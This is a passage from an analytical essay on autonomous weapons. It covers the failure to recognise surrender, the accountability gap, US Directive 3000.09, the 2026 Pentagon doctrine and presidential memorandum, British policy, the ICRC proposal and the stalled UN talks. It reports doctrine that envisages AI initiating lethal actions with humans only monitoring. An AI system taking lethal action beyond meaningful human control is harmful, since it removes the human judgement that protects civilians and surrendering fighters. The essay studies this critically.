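Ramos's distinction between environments is sensible, but his claim that no amount of data could close the gap is much stronger than his evidence supports. A program doesn't have to understand childhood to tell a child from a bomber more often than an exhausted lieutenant does. Testing is needed to find out whether it can, since one firefight in which a human was wrong cannot settle the question. His experience does support the more modest claim that someone should consider other explanations for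 the reports even when every source agrees, and a weapon that acts as soon as its score passes a cut-off omits this check.

### Surrender and rare events

A fighter who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes protected at that moment. According to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, the ICRC stresses that his status can change within seconds and that recognising surrender may require reading a gesture in context. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's work on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, adds in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* that a fighter may be wounded, or civilians may enter the area after launch.

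A weapon's overall accuracy can hide a failure to recognise surrender. Suppose one fighter in a hundred is surrendering when the weapon finds him, and the weapon never recognises surrender. It will make the right decision about 99% of fighters and unlawfully attack every one who surrenders. To detect this, an army has to test surrender separately, with people who kneel, wave a shirt or are too badly hurt to raise their arms.

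Autonomous weapons may fail to recognise surrender. Engineers might train a program to recognise the common gestures, and people also kill those who surrender, sometimes on purpose. But fighters who learn that raising their hands does not stop a drone have a reason to keep shooting, and enemy fighters may fake surrender if they learn that the gestures always stop an attack.

### A death that nobody decided

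If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, prosecutors may find nobody who decided to attack that person. The programmer wrote general instructions, and the officer launched a weapon that had passed its tests. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law does not cover this kind of killing because it governs human decisions.

States can answer that the officer who activates the weapon is responsible for what follows. This is reasonable if the officer knew, or could have found out, how the weapon was likely to behave. It is less fair if the army never measured the error rate. A human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished either. The inspector general, for example, called the Kabul strike an honest mistake.

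Some people object to machines killing people even if the machines are accurate and someone accepts the blame. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC wrote in a joint appeal, quoted by Savage Minds, that the autonomous targeting of humans would cross "a moral red line". On this view, an attack should kill someone only if a human has judged that that particular person may be killed.

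Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that older weapons also kill without a human decision about each person. A gunner who shells a trench does not judge each man in it, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Critics of autonomous weapons can reply that the gunner at least knows when and where the shells will fall, and that many countries have banned anti-personnel mines partly because nobody controls whom they kill.

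Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that human operators would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 50. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths must prefer the weapons, while someone who thinks every killing needs a human judgement must accept 50 more deaths to preserve it. The families of those 50 could reasonably ask how that judgement benefited them. At present neither side has to face this choice, because no public evidence shows that the weapons would kill fewer civilians. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that evidence could remove.

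### American rules

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department last updated it in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can come before launch, when someone decides where and when to use the weapon, so the phrase does not require a person to approve each target.

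The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials. It does not specify a maximum error rate or a calibration test. The Pentagon refuses to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers apply either in practice.

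In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished document, and its account appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions at present, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they do not authorise any weapon today. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

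A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may be true of current systems even if doctrine plans for different ones.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and no new text appears to have been published by late November. Gallego had questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

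The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, and defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It does not specify the required performance or the conditions. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. Those methods could include calibration tests, though the government may classify them.

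The Pentagon's existing guidance on responsible AI, a 2021 memo, calls for verification and real-time monitoring but is not binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidance. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody will notice when a weapon that passed its tests starts to fail in new conditions.

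### British policy

British governments have long said that they do not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* quotes the Ministry of Defence's requirement for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording, like the American phrase, lets the amount of involvement vary. A House of Lords committee asked in 2023 for meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and the government replied that it was already committed to such control.

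In February 2026 the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems, which it thought were out of date. Semafor reported in June that officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said that an army must be able to remove the human from the decision when necessary. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports a later parliamentary answer in which the defence minister Luke Pollard said that people must stay responsible and that such weapons must provide for human involvement. No minister has published how accurate a weapon would have to be before the human could be removed from the decision.

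### The ICRC's proposal and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting what they may attack, where and for how long, and requiring an effective way to switch them off. These limits address the threshold problem because a weapon that may attack only warships for one hour in one stretch of sea will meet fewer situations that its programmers did not foresee. The ICRC does not specify how predictable a weapon's effects must be.

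Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

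The parties agreed instead to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and to decide later whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are understandable, because the major powers have agreed to help write a text but not to any limit.

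Roth claims that American and Russian lawyers had already weakened a provision in September's preparatory report that would have required humans to review AI-generated targets before a strike. He also objects that the talks leave out software that picks targets for ordinary weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone would therefore not cover a system such as Lavender.

### What the rules require

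| Rule or proposal | Human role | Required accuracy, calibration or certainty |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Testing and review, with no stated minimum |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Human monitoring envisaged for future systems | None reported |
| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Commanders remain accountable | Reliability and standard tests, with no figure |
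| British policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | No published minimum |
| ICRC proposal | Human limits on use, and a way to switch the weapon off | Predictable effects, with no figure |
| UN instrument due by 2028 | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |

The general law of war still applies to all these weapons, including the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. But nobody has turned that presumption into a test that a weapon must pass. Requiring a human role cannot replace such a test, because a person supervising a weapon needs to know its error rate to judge when to stop it.

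A government could require that a weapon attack no more than one in a thousand of the civilian vehicles it encounters, in the kind of terrain where troops will use it. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters with no mistaken attack. For a drone, they could collect these cheaply by flying it unarmed over ordinary traffic and recording what it would have struck, but they would have to repeat the test after every major software change. Testing a weapon meant for people would be much harder, because testers would need thousands of realistic encounters with civilians, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender. Actors on a training ground may not behave as frightened people do.
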